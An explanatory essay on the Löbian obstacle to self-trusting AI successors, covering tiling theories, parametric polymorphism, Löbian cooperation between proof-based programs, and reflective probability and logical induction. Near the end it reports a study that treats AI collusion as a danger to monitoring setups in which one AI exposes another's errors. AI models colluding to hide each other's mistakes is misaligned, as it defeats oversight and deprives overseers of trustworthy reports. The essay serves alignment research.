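Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had emphasised how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the requirement is needed because a successor would not be any smarter than its parent if the parent could check what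 it would do in every situation.

People often manage this kind of trust. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games. As *Vingean reflection* explains, this gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, who doesn't plan every step but trusts their future self to work out the rest.

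In the formal model, the principle lets A1 mention A0's actions only in general statements such as "for every act b, if A0 does b, then it has a proof of Safe(b)". Because A1's five-line argument doesn't specify which act A0 will choose, it satisfies the principle but needs line 3 for every act.

Line 3 would be unnecessary if A1 checked each of A0's proofs. Suppose A0 must send A1 its proof of Safe(b) before acting, and A1 checks it line by line. Both agents use T, so A1 now has its own proof of Safe(b) and can approve the act. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because T can prove "if T proves S, then S" for any sentence S that it proves.

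This could work well as supervision, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But it defeats the purpose of building a successor. A0 has to wait for permission before every act, and A1 learns each act in advance. If A0 is a rewritten version of A1 running on the same hardware, A1 no longer exists to check its proofs. And if A0 builds an agent of its own, someone must check that agent's proofs too.

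Checking each change to a system is less demanding than checking each action. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes programs that can modify the interpreter that runs them, provided each change comes with a proof. A language model may propose the change and write the proof, but only a small, independent checker can accept the change.

In one of her examples, a change lets the interpreter treat a number applied to other numbers as multiplication, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24. The change passes because it extends the language without altering what existing programs do. A change that would double every numerical result fails because no proof exists that it preserves the behavior of existing programs.

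Once the checker has admitted a change, nobody needs to check each later calculation, because the proof covers every program that the new interpreter might run. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. The proof is about how the interpreter computes, so the checker doesn't have to assume that everything the interpreter might prove in future is true.

The Löbian obstacle arises when a successor's safety depends on the truth of conclusions it has yet to reach. Soares and Fallenstein contrast two military machines. Engineers could use existing verification methods to ensure that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that must run an entire war would be a different kind of problem. The general would have to invent strategies its designers had not considered, and the designers would have to rely on its reasoning about those strategies.

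Amin's systems can also change the conditions for admitting a change. Each of these changes must go through another checker one level up, so the standard for judging a change is always outside the part that is changing. A1 has no outside checker when it decides whether to let A0 replace it entirely.

### From the model to real agents

The obstacle Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described comes from formalising self-improvement in the most straightforward way, and they did not conclude that real AIs would be unable to improve themselves. Most of their paper looks for ways round the obstacle. They showed that technical methods could avoid it, but thought these methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles about rational coherence. They left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

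The model is also narrow. Its rule treats G and the default alike, so A1 can approve a successor that never does anything. Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that these agents do not maximise utility, whereas researchers more often model AI agents as utility maximisers. In the register example, an expected-utility maximiser would act on a guess if it were 99% confident, but A1 would wait for a proof.

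Hibbard also questioned how much certainty proofs can provide about the outside world. An agent has to assume probabilities for the environments it might be in and for the reliability of its own memory. He regarded these assumptions as arbitrary, so he thought proofs about the environment would be no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right for an agent in an uncertain world. If A1 has misread the label on a register, its proof about the $20 may be valid but have a false conclusion. A1 would have the same trouble with line 3 even if it knew everything about the registers, so the objection doesn't remove the obstacle. But it does mean that removing the obstacle would not make the agent's predictions certain.

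Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would have to reason under uncertainty, but they defended the logical model as a starting point because people already use formal verification where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. An AI might want similar confidence before making a dangerous change to itself. That is a reason to study the model, but it isn't evidence that future AIs will work this way. Over a decade later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, wrote that tiling theorems were still a long way from offering significant practical advice.

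### A goal that both agents already have

A0 is also assumed to have the same goal as A1. This is easy to check for the registers, because both programs can contain the same formula for the sum and product. It is harder if the successor understands the world differently. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent whose goal is to produce diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, copying the goal's wording exactly would not determine what counts as an atom in the new description.

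A goal can carry over perfectly to a successor without being a good goal. A1 checks only whether building A0 leads to G or to the default, not whether G is good. The five-line argument stays the same if G is Breaker's goal, "someone breaks a promise". Breaker cannot approve an equally strong successor for the same reason that Keeper can't, so their failures are not evidence that either has a bad goal.

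A successful repair would not favour Keeper over Breaker either. If it let agents build successors as strong as themselves and with the same goal, Breaker's successors would keep trying to break promises, just as Keeper's would keep trying to keep them. Reliable tiling could make things worse when an agent has a bad goal, because its successors would be less likely to drift away from that goal by accident.

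MIRI's researchers treated these as separate problems. Soares and Fallenstein distinguished building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given from specifying beneficial goals, and they called a system "aligned" only if it reliably pursues beneficial ones. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a later paper on successors, likewise presented an agent's reasoning about its future versions as only one aspect of the alignment problem. Demski and Garrabrant called the further problem of getting the right goal into an agent one builds "value loading". One of the main difficulties they list is that we don't know what we want.

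Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later proposed a broader definition of trust that comes closer to the question of good values. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The first agent can be a human and the second an AI, so we can ask whether people would have reason to want an AI to be different. This judges the AI by something other than its own goal, but the judgment depends on what those people want, and the definition doesn't settle whether they want the right things.

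## Repairs that let an agent trust an equally strong successor

A line of agents whose theories step down towards PA must end, but Marcello Herreshoff found a sequence of theories, H₀, H₁, H₂, …, that steps down forever. He and Yudkowsky included it in their 2013 paper. Each theory proves that the next is sound, so an agent that uses H₀ can approve a successor that uses H₁, which can approve one that uses H₂, and so on.

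### A descent with no bottom

The sequence depends on a condition about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each Hₙ consists of PA plus axioms of the form "if ψ(n), then whatever Hₙ₊₁ proves is true". If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n. PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding n, so Hₙ can drop the condition and prove that Hₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

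The condition keeps the theories consistent. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, adapts the proof of this to a related sequence. The proof for Herreshoff's sequence starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent and that the first number to violate ψ is, for example, 1,000. The extra axioms of H₁₀₀₀ then have a false condition, so H₁₀₀₀ proves only what PA proves. H₉₉₉ is PA plus the reflection principle for PA, and H₀ is 1,000 levels up an ordinary finite tower, which ZFC can prove consistent. The same argument works for any other first violation, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

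Suppose H₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, H₀ is too.

The drawback is that every agent in the line believes that ZFC is inconsistent, and Löb's theorem shows why. Let χ be the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent", which means that ψ fails for some number.

1. Suppose PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves χ.
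2. Each Hₙ contains PA, so Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ proves χ.
3. Hₙ also proves that if ψ(n) fails, χ is true, and that if ψ(n) holds, whatever Hₙ₊₁ proves is true, including χ.
4. So every Hₙ proves χ.

This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves χ, then every theory in the sequence proves χ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves χ, so they all prove χ.

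An agent with this belief can test one number after another and never find the contradiction it expects. The belief could still affect what it does. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC and achieves the agent's goal when it finds one. The agent can prove that switching the machine on leads to the goal, so its rule permits it to switch the machine on and wait, even though the machine will never achieve the goal if ZFC is consistent.

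Fallenstein's own sequence, developed with Paul Christiano, avoids the false belief by requiring less trust. Its theories are F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, where Fₙ is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are consistent, so their axioms are true and the theories are sound.

If a parent agent knows that its successor's theory is consistent, it can rely on the theory's proofs about some goals. One such goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming a computer could check whether the world still exists at any given time. If the theory proved that some act would never destroy the world, but the act destroyed it at time t, the theory could also prove that the world was destroyed at time t, so it would be inconsistent. The same reasoning covers any goal that requires a condition to hold at every time, provided a program can check the condition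 at each time.

Each Fₙ is a little stronger than the next, because it proves the next consistent. Logicians also compare theories by their proof-theoretic ordinals, which measure roughly how far along the ordinals a theory can justify induction. These ordinals never rise along the sequence and cannot fall forever, so from some point on they are all equal. An agent that starts with a theory past that point can have any number of successors, each as strong as the last by this measure.

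For each particular n, Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, but PA cannot prove that this holds for every n. If it could, F₀ would be inconsistent, by an argument like Löb's.

### The button that nobody presses

The successor's consistency is not enough for the many goals that require something to happen eventually. Suppose there is an infinite sequence of agents, one for each time step, and each can press a button or leave it alone. An agent succeeds if it or any later agent presses the button. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

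Let each agent's theory prove that the next agent's theory is sound, as Herreshoff's theories do. Then any agent can reason:

*The next agent will either press the button or find a proof that some agent after it will. Whatever the next agent proves is true. Either way, a later agent will press the button, so I can leave it alone.*

Every agent reasons this way, so nobody presses the button, a failure called the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces it to the sequence of theories, each of which treats the next as sound. It also describes a version with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle.

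The paradox shows that no other choice of ψ could have made Herreshoff's theories sound. In any infinite sequence of theories that a program can generate, if each theory contains PA and proves the next one sound, then every theory proves that some later agent will press the button. No later agent does, so none of the theories is sound.

A deadline removes the problem. If someone must press the button by step 1,000, the agent at that step finds no proof that a later agent will press it in time, so it presses the button itself. Alternatively, each agent could pass its successor a lower number than it received, and the agent that receives 0 must press the button. Both methods add a countdown to the task, and a designer has to choose where it starts. The agents may still wait until the last permitted moment.

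### Safety for an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets parent and successor use the same theory. The theory, K, is PA with an extra symbol κ (kappa) that stands for an unspecified natural number. Its extra axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and K proves that κ has some property, then κ − 1 has that property.

Each agent may act only if K proves that the act is safe for the next κ steps. A parent can then approve a successor as follows:

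1. Building the successor takes one step, and the parent can check directly that this step is safe.
2. The successor will act only if K proves that its act is safe for κ steps.
3. If κ is greater than 0, the new axiom implies that the successor's act is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. One step plus κ − 1 steps is κ steps, so building the successor is safe for κ steps.

If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. So K proves that building the successor is safe for κ steps in either case, and the parent may build it. The successor can use the same argument to build an agent of its own.

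The designers have good reason to rely on K if they accept PA. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so all of K's axioms are true. If K's axioms are true when κ is 5, then whatever K proves about κ is true of 5, which is what the new axioms require when κ is 6. The same step works for every number, so by induction K's axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. An act that K proves safe for κ steps is therefore safe for any number of steps.

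Löb's theorem causes no contradiction here because K cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would prove its own consistency. For an ordinary sentence A that doesn't mention κ, K proves only "if κ is greater than 0 and K proves A, then A". So an agent that finds a record of a proof that some act is good can conclude only that the act is good *if κ is greater than 0*. Each agent has to allow that no steps may remain, although its designers know that K's theorems hold for every value of κ.

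The method also favours goals that an agent can meet one step at a time, such as "keep the reactor cool for κ steps". It does not suit "press the button eventually", because the agent cannot prove that anyone will press the button within κ steps when κ might be 0. The designer could substitute "for κ steps, do nothing that makes pressing impossible", but an agent could satisfy that goal forever without pressing the button.

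In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related method in HOL4, a proof assistant that uses the same logic as Harrison's HOL Light. They first built a model of HOL inside HOL, assuming that a very large set exists, and showed how to make a statement mean the same inside the model as outside it. This gave them a usable principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". With an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, they extended the principle to what they called model polymorphism. Roughly, the unknown number in this version counts levels of the hierarchy. Like Harrison's stronger result, the method depends on an assumption about large sets that HOL cannot prove.

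### A program that must accept chocolate

A simpler model drops the registers, reactors and buttons. Someone asks a program X one of two questions: "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Here is the code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?" We want X to say yes to chocolate, and we want the same of every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which introduced the puzzle, calls a program that achieves this a winner and any other a loser.

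Assume that PA is sound and that X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence. X always says yes to chocolate, and could use any of these rules for successors:

| X accepts Y if… | Does X accept itself? | Does X accept any losers? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No |
| Y has exactly the same code as X | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | No | No |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | Yes | Yes, all of them |
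| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | Yes | No |

The fourth rule fails because, by Löb's theorem, it makes X accept any loser Y. Let A be the sentence "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". X accepts Y exactly when PA proves A. If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y must be a winner, because winners accept only winners. So PA proves "if X accepts Y, then A", which is equivalent to □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, so X accepts Y.

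Counting the steps to a loss repairs the rule. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X cannot lose in one step, so if PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, so no program it accepts can lose in two, and the argument continues for every number of steps. This repair replaces "safe forever" with "safe for n steps, for every n", as parametric polymorphism does.

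In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) tried a different repair, which changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. Let T be any sound theory to which Gödel's theorems apply. His first definition calls a program good₁ if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors starting with it says yes to chocolate. Equivalently, the program says yes to chocolate and accepts only good₁ programs.

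Let P be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good₁. P is in fact good₁, because T is sound. But P refuses a copy of itself:

1. Suppose T proves that P is good₁, so that P accepts only programs that are good₁.
2. P accepts whatever T proves good₁. So for every program Y, T proves "if T proves that Y is good₁, then Y is good₁".
3. Let Y be R, a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T proves that R is good₁.
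4. T can also check that R refuses chocolate, so it proves that R is not good₁. T is therefore inconsistent.

Payor's second definition adds a proof requirement. A program is good₂ if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good₂. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about provability, so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula for it. Let Q be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good₂.

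To accept a copy of itself, Q needs a proof that Q is good₂. Q takes the chocolate, so the remaining condition is that if Q accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good₂. Q accepts Y only when T proves this, so the condition reduces to "if T proves that Y is good₂, then T proves that Y is good₂". T can prove this trivially, so Q accepts itself.

Q also accepts P and everything that P accepts. A reader of the post worried that the self-referential definition might have many solutions, so that programs using different ones would reject each other. He withdrew the objection when he saw that Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

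We can see from outside T that Q is safe. If Q accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good₂, and since T is sound, Y really is good₂. So Y takes the chocolate, and T proves that each successor Y accepts is good₂, and so on down the chain. T cannot complete this argument, because each step assumes that T is sound. T can prove only that every accepted successor will come with a proof. Q works because its designer decided that such a proof is enough.

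Q still rejects some safe successors. Let W be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves *that T proves* that Y is good₂. Because T is sound, W accepts exactly the same programs as Q. But for Q to accept W, T would have to prove "if T proves that T proves that Y is good₂, then T proves that Y is good₂" for every Y. Let Y be R again. T proves that R is not good₂, so T would be inconsistent if it also proved that R is good₂. For R, the sentence therefore becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem, T could prove it only if T also proved □⊥, its own inconsistency. Because T is sound, it does not prove □⊥, so Q rejects W. Payor notes that trust in proofs of limited length would be enough for Q to accept W.

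He calls the repair brittle because it works by inserting an extra reference to proof just before a successor starts its own search for proofs. The goal also makes no difference. If the definitions required answering yes to "Would you like to torment a captive?", Q would accept itself by the same trivial proof.

### Whether the obstacle rests on a bad definition of trust

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions whether any repair is necessary. An agent that cannot prove its successor's conclusions true cannot prove its own conclusions true either, yet it acts on its own. The essay compares this with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that our expectations about the world have no purely logical basis. Whether a conclusion is true depends on what its symbols stand for, and the rules of inference don't determine that. For example, a chess program that doesn't know about castling can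 follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong about a position.

On this view, an agent trusts its own logic when it acts, and it should extend that trust to a valid proof from any source, including a successor. The essay's author added in the comments that trust should be reflexive, and that a definition is faulty if it implies that an agent doesn't trust itself.

In the discussion of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Abram Demski replied that he couldn't see what the agent would do differently. He considered two readings. If the agent concludes that its logic is sound, it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. If the designers stop worrying about whether it can reach that conclusion, the agent is unchanged and still refuses to build its successor. Adding the logic's soundness as an axiom doesn't help either, because the enlarged theory would prove the old one sound, but not itself.

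Demski also distinguished using a logic from endorsing it, much as someone can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. A proof-based agent uses its whole theory whenever it acts, but it can only endorse a weaker theory in general. The author answered that A1 need only accept the valid proofs that A0 produces, and that making sure A0 acts on them properly is a separate problem. Demski thought the point was to hand over the action, since Löb's theorem never stopped A1 from accepting a proof it had already seen.

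Demski later conceded that he had insisted too stubbornly on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, since the 2013 paper had claimed only that Löb's theorem *seems* to create one. The essay seems right that A1's designers can reasonably trust A0 without a proof in T. But A1 will not build A0 until somebody changes the rule it acts on. Payor's second definition is one such change. It lets the program accept a successor whose choices will come with proofs, and leaves it to the programmers to believe that those proofs are true.

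### Programs that cooperate because each can prove the other will

Löb's theorem can also help agents rely on each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

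The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Adding just a comment to one of two copies makes both defect. This is like the chocolate program that accepts only successors with identical code.

FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. Each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, so one might expect both to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

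The reason is simpler without the length limit. Let E be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If E has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and E is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so PA proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E. Each FairBot then finds its proof and cooperates.

Here □E → E is true because the programs act on the proof, just as the doctor's assurance in Smullyan's story was true because belief brought about the cure. Proving that an act is good does not make it good. Löb's theorem is therefore useful to FairBot but dangerous to an agent that trusts its moral verdicts in advance.

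Real programs can search only a limited number of proofs, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Roughly, suppose a theory proves that, for every k, a short enough proof of p(k) would make p(k) true. If the permitted length grows fast enough with k, the theory proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k. It follows that two programs with different code will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and both can search far enough. If the proof system is sound, such a program can also avoid ever cooperating with a defector.

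A lemma due to James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation. It states that if T proves □(□A → A) → A, then T proves A:

1. T proves A → (□A → A), which is a tautology.
2. T proves □A → □(□A → A), by conditions 1 and 2.
3. T proves □A → A, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. T proves □(□A → A), by condition 1.
5. T proves A, from line 4 and the assumption.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs no self-referential sentence and doesn't use condition 3. To apply the lemma, let A be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each member cooperate if T proves □A → A. If T proves □A → A, everyone cooperates, so the lemma's assumption holds. T therefore proves that everyone cooperates, however many members there are. A defector cannot exploit the rule if T is sound, because by Löb's theorem T proves □A → A only when it also proves A.

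*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check results of this kind for programs with limited proof searches. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, about 159,000 lines. The paper also settles an open problem about DupocBot, which follows FairBot's rule and defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

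The solution uses a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot and CupodBot into each other, so they must make opposite choices when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because the proof system is sound, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

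Some other pairings remain unsettled because they depend on proving that a search will fail. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot. Against DupocBot, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, finds none, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof, within its own length limit, that a search with the same limit fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if such a proof fits, their system can also prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length n. Nobody knows whether the system can prove this. Two FairBots avoid the difficulty because each relies on the other's search succeeding.

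The paper treats cooperation between AIs as a possible danger, because some safety methods rely on one AI to expose another's mistakes and fail if the two agree to keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including DupocBot, in which the kinds that scored better became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, every population ended in full cooperation. Cooperation generally fell when the programs knew less about one another. Proof-based trust would therefore work as well for AIs that are hiding each other's errors as for AIs that are trying to help.

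## Agents that trust themselves in probabilities

FairBot and the chocolate programs rely on proofs. People, and artificial agents in most designs, act on beliefs they hold with varying confidence. Löb's theorem is about proof, so it doesn't apply directly to such agents. But self-reference still limits how precisely they can know their own degrees of belief.

### A language that contains its own probabilities

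By Tarski's theorem, the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can still contain its own probability function. MIRI's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), describes this as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Let P(A) be the agent's probability for the sentence A. P has to be coherent. This means that it gives every theorem of the agent's theory T probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and that P(A) always equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). The language also has a symbol for P, so the agent can have beliefs about its own probabilities. The reflection principle requires those beliefs to be accurate. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

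if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

So whenever the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does.

Let W be the sentence "The agent assigns this sentence a probability below 30 percent". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists and that T proves W ↔ P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3.

1. Suppose P(W) is 0.2. The agent is then certain that its probability for W lies between 0.1 and 0.3. So it is certain that W is true, and P(W) is 1, not 0.2. The same goes for any other value below 0.3.
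2. Suppose P(W) is 0.4. The agent is certain that its probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so it is certain that W is false, and P(W) is 0. The same goes for any other value above 0.3.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

This last value causes no contradiction, because 0.3 doesn't lie strictly inside any interval that ends at 0.3. The agent is certain that its probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and it can make the interval as narrow as it likes, but it never finds out whether the probability is below 0.3. It assigns a probability of 30 percent to "below" and 70 percent to "0.3 or above". An agent that knew its probabilities exactly would run into the paradox again.

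The proof that some P satisfies the principle uses a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. It matches each coherent P with the set of all coherent probability functions that assign accurate probabilities to statements about P. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set.

### What the construction costs

If W is true, P(⌜W⌝) is below 0.3 but within 1/n of it for every ordinary positive whole number n. No ordinary number is that close to 0.3 without being equal to it. An agent that is unsure about W must therefore give some probability to structures that contain extra elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, like those in Artemov's argument about Con(PA). *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent P satisfying the principle gives *all* its probability to such structures.

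*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that an agent whose probabilities are defined by a formula of arithmetic cannot give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Such a formula would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

The agent also can't believe that its probabilities are as good as they are. Let R be the statement that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the agent must give R probability 0. The sentence W offers a quick way to see why. If R is true, the three steps above apply, so P(⌜W⌝) is exactly 0.3 and W is false. R and W therefore can't both be true. Since the agent gives W 30 percent, it can give R at most 70 percent. A similar sentence with a threshold of 99 percent leaves at most 1 percent for R, and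 higher thresholds leave still less. The agent has accurate beliefs about each of its probabilities, but it rejects the general statement that it has them. (A weaker principle, about the average of the agent's estimates, can avoid this result.)

No program can compute P, even if we drop the reflection principle. Suppose a program could calculate P(A) as closely as we liked. It could then sort all sentences into two bins by refining each estimate until it could exclude either 0 or 1. Every provable sentence would go into the first bin and every refutable one into the second, with undecided sentences in either. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* points out that no program can do this. To see why, let program C, a relative of the contrarian program, run the sorter on the sentence "C outputs 1", then output 0 if the sentence goes into the first bin and 1 if it goes into the second.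 T can prove what C outputs from the steps of its run. The sentence is therefore in the wrong bin either way, since T refutes it if it is in the first and proves it if it is in the second.

The same post constructs a P that a program could compute with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts. Without the oracle, a program can still produce estimates that eventually converge on the right probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any stage. The reflective oracles from the procrastination paradox are similar. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses them to build players who can predict themselves and each other, and the players' beliefs can also be computed only as the limit of such estimates.

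The post's construction works only if T can't settle how P behaves. The definition of P therefore begins with a search for a proof in T that P does *not* behave in some particular way. If the search finds one, P behaves in exactly that way, so a consistent T can't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour. The post acknowledges that this makes the result less useful for agents, which would want to use T to reason about their own beliefs.

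### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, an agent certain of "if P(⌜A⌝) is at least 0.99, then A" would also be certain of A.

The absurdity ⊥ is a counterexample. A coherent agent gives ⊥ probability 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that P(⌜⊥⌝) is below 0.99. It is therefore certain of "if P(⌜⊥⌝) is at least 0.99, then ⊥", because it is certain that the "if" part is false. But it is not certain of ⊥. The corresponding argument fails for a consistent theory that meets the hypotheses of Gödel's second theorem, because such a theory can't prove that ⊥ has no proof.

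Löb's proof breaks down at line 5, □S → □□S, when "is provable" is replaced with "has probability at least 0.99". The line would then require the agent to be certain that P(S) is at least 0.99 whenever that is true. Under the reflection principle, if P(S) is exactly 0.99, the agent is certain that P(S) exceeds any given fraction below 0.99, such as 0.98999. But it isn't certain that P(S) is at least 0.99, as the proof requires.

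An agent of this kind can therefore avoid the collapse that followed when a proof-based agent trusted its verdict on act c (tormenting a captive). Suppose the agent assigns "c is good" a probability of 2 percent. It can be certain that *if* it assigns "c is good" a probability of 99 percent, then c is good, and still leave the probability at 2 percent.

This trust is worth little, though, since the agent is certain of the conditional only because it is certain that it doesn't hold the belief in question. The agent also can't be certain of every conditional of this form. If V is equivalent to "P(⌜V⌝) is below 0.99", then "if P(⌜V⌝) is at least 0.99, then V" is true exactly when V is, so the agent gives it the same probability as V, 99 percent.

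More importantly, P never changes. The agent is certain of every theorem from the start, so it never has to rely on a conclusion it hasn't reached yet. As Demski and colleagues note, Armstrong didn't go on to prove that any agent would approve its successors. Such a proof requires an agent whose beliefs improve as it thinks.

### A market in sentences

Someone with limited time can reasonably be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces coherence with a weaker requirement that a program can meet.

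Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices. Each sentence is like a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and on day n the agent will buy or sell at its current price, Pₙ(A). A theorem prover works through the consequences of a theory T and publishes a few more each day. The agent bets against traders, which are programs that compute each day's trades from the prices. A trader must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. Garrabrant's group described a program that meets this condition for any theory with computable axioms.

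For example, suppose a program can quickly write down one theorem for each day, but the proofs take the prover centuries. If the agent kept pricing these theorems at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share in each and collect a dollar when each was proved. A logical inductor's prices for them must therefore approach $1, even before the proofs are found. If nobody has a fast way to predict distant digits of π, the inductor's price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

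A logical inductor can also come to trust a theory in a way that the theory can't justify. Suppose the inductor uses PA. If PA is consistent, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction of up to 10ⁿ symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true if 10ⁿ is replaced by any other function of n that a program can calculate. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor can learn to trust it in the same way, although ZFC is much stronger than PA. But its probability for "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove that sentence.

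The market can also handle paradoxical sentences. If a sentence for each day n is equivalent to "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the agent's prices for these sentences approach 80 cents, ending up so close that no trader can reliably tell whether they are above or below it.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Let f(n) be some day after day n. An agent that trusts itself should not expect its prices to move in a particular direction between the two days. A logical inductor meets this condition in the long run, because its price on day n approaches its expected price for day f(n).

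*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why an agent needs more than the expectation that its future probabilities will average out to its current ones in order to trust itself. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 50 percent. It is sure that tomorrow it will learn whether A is true, and also sure that it will react insanely and believe the opposite. It still expects tomorrow's probability to average 50 percent.

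A better requirement is that if the agent learned that it would later give A more than 90 percent, it would give A at least 90 percent now. But this fails if A is equivalent to "I will later give A less than 90 percent". On learning that its later probability will be above 90 percent, the agent should conclude that A is false. The theorem avoids this case by blurring the threshold slightly. It has these ingredients:

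- φₙ is a sentence for each day n, which a program can write down in polynomial time.
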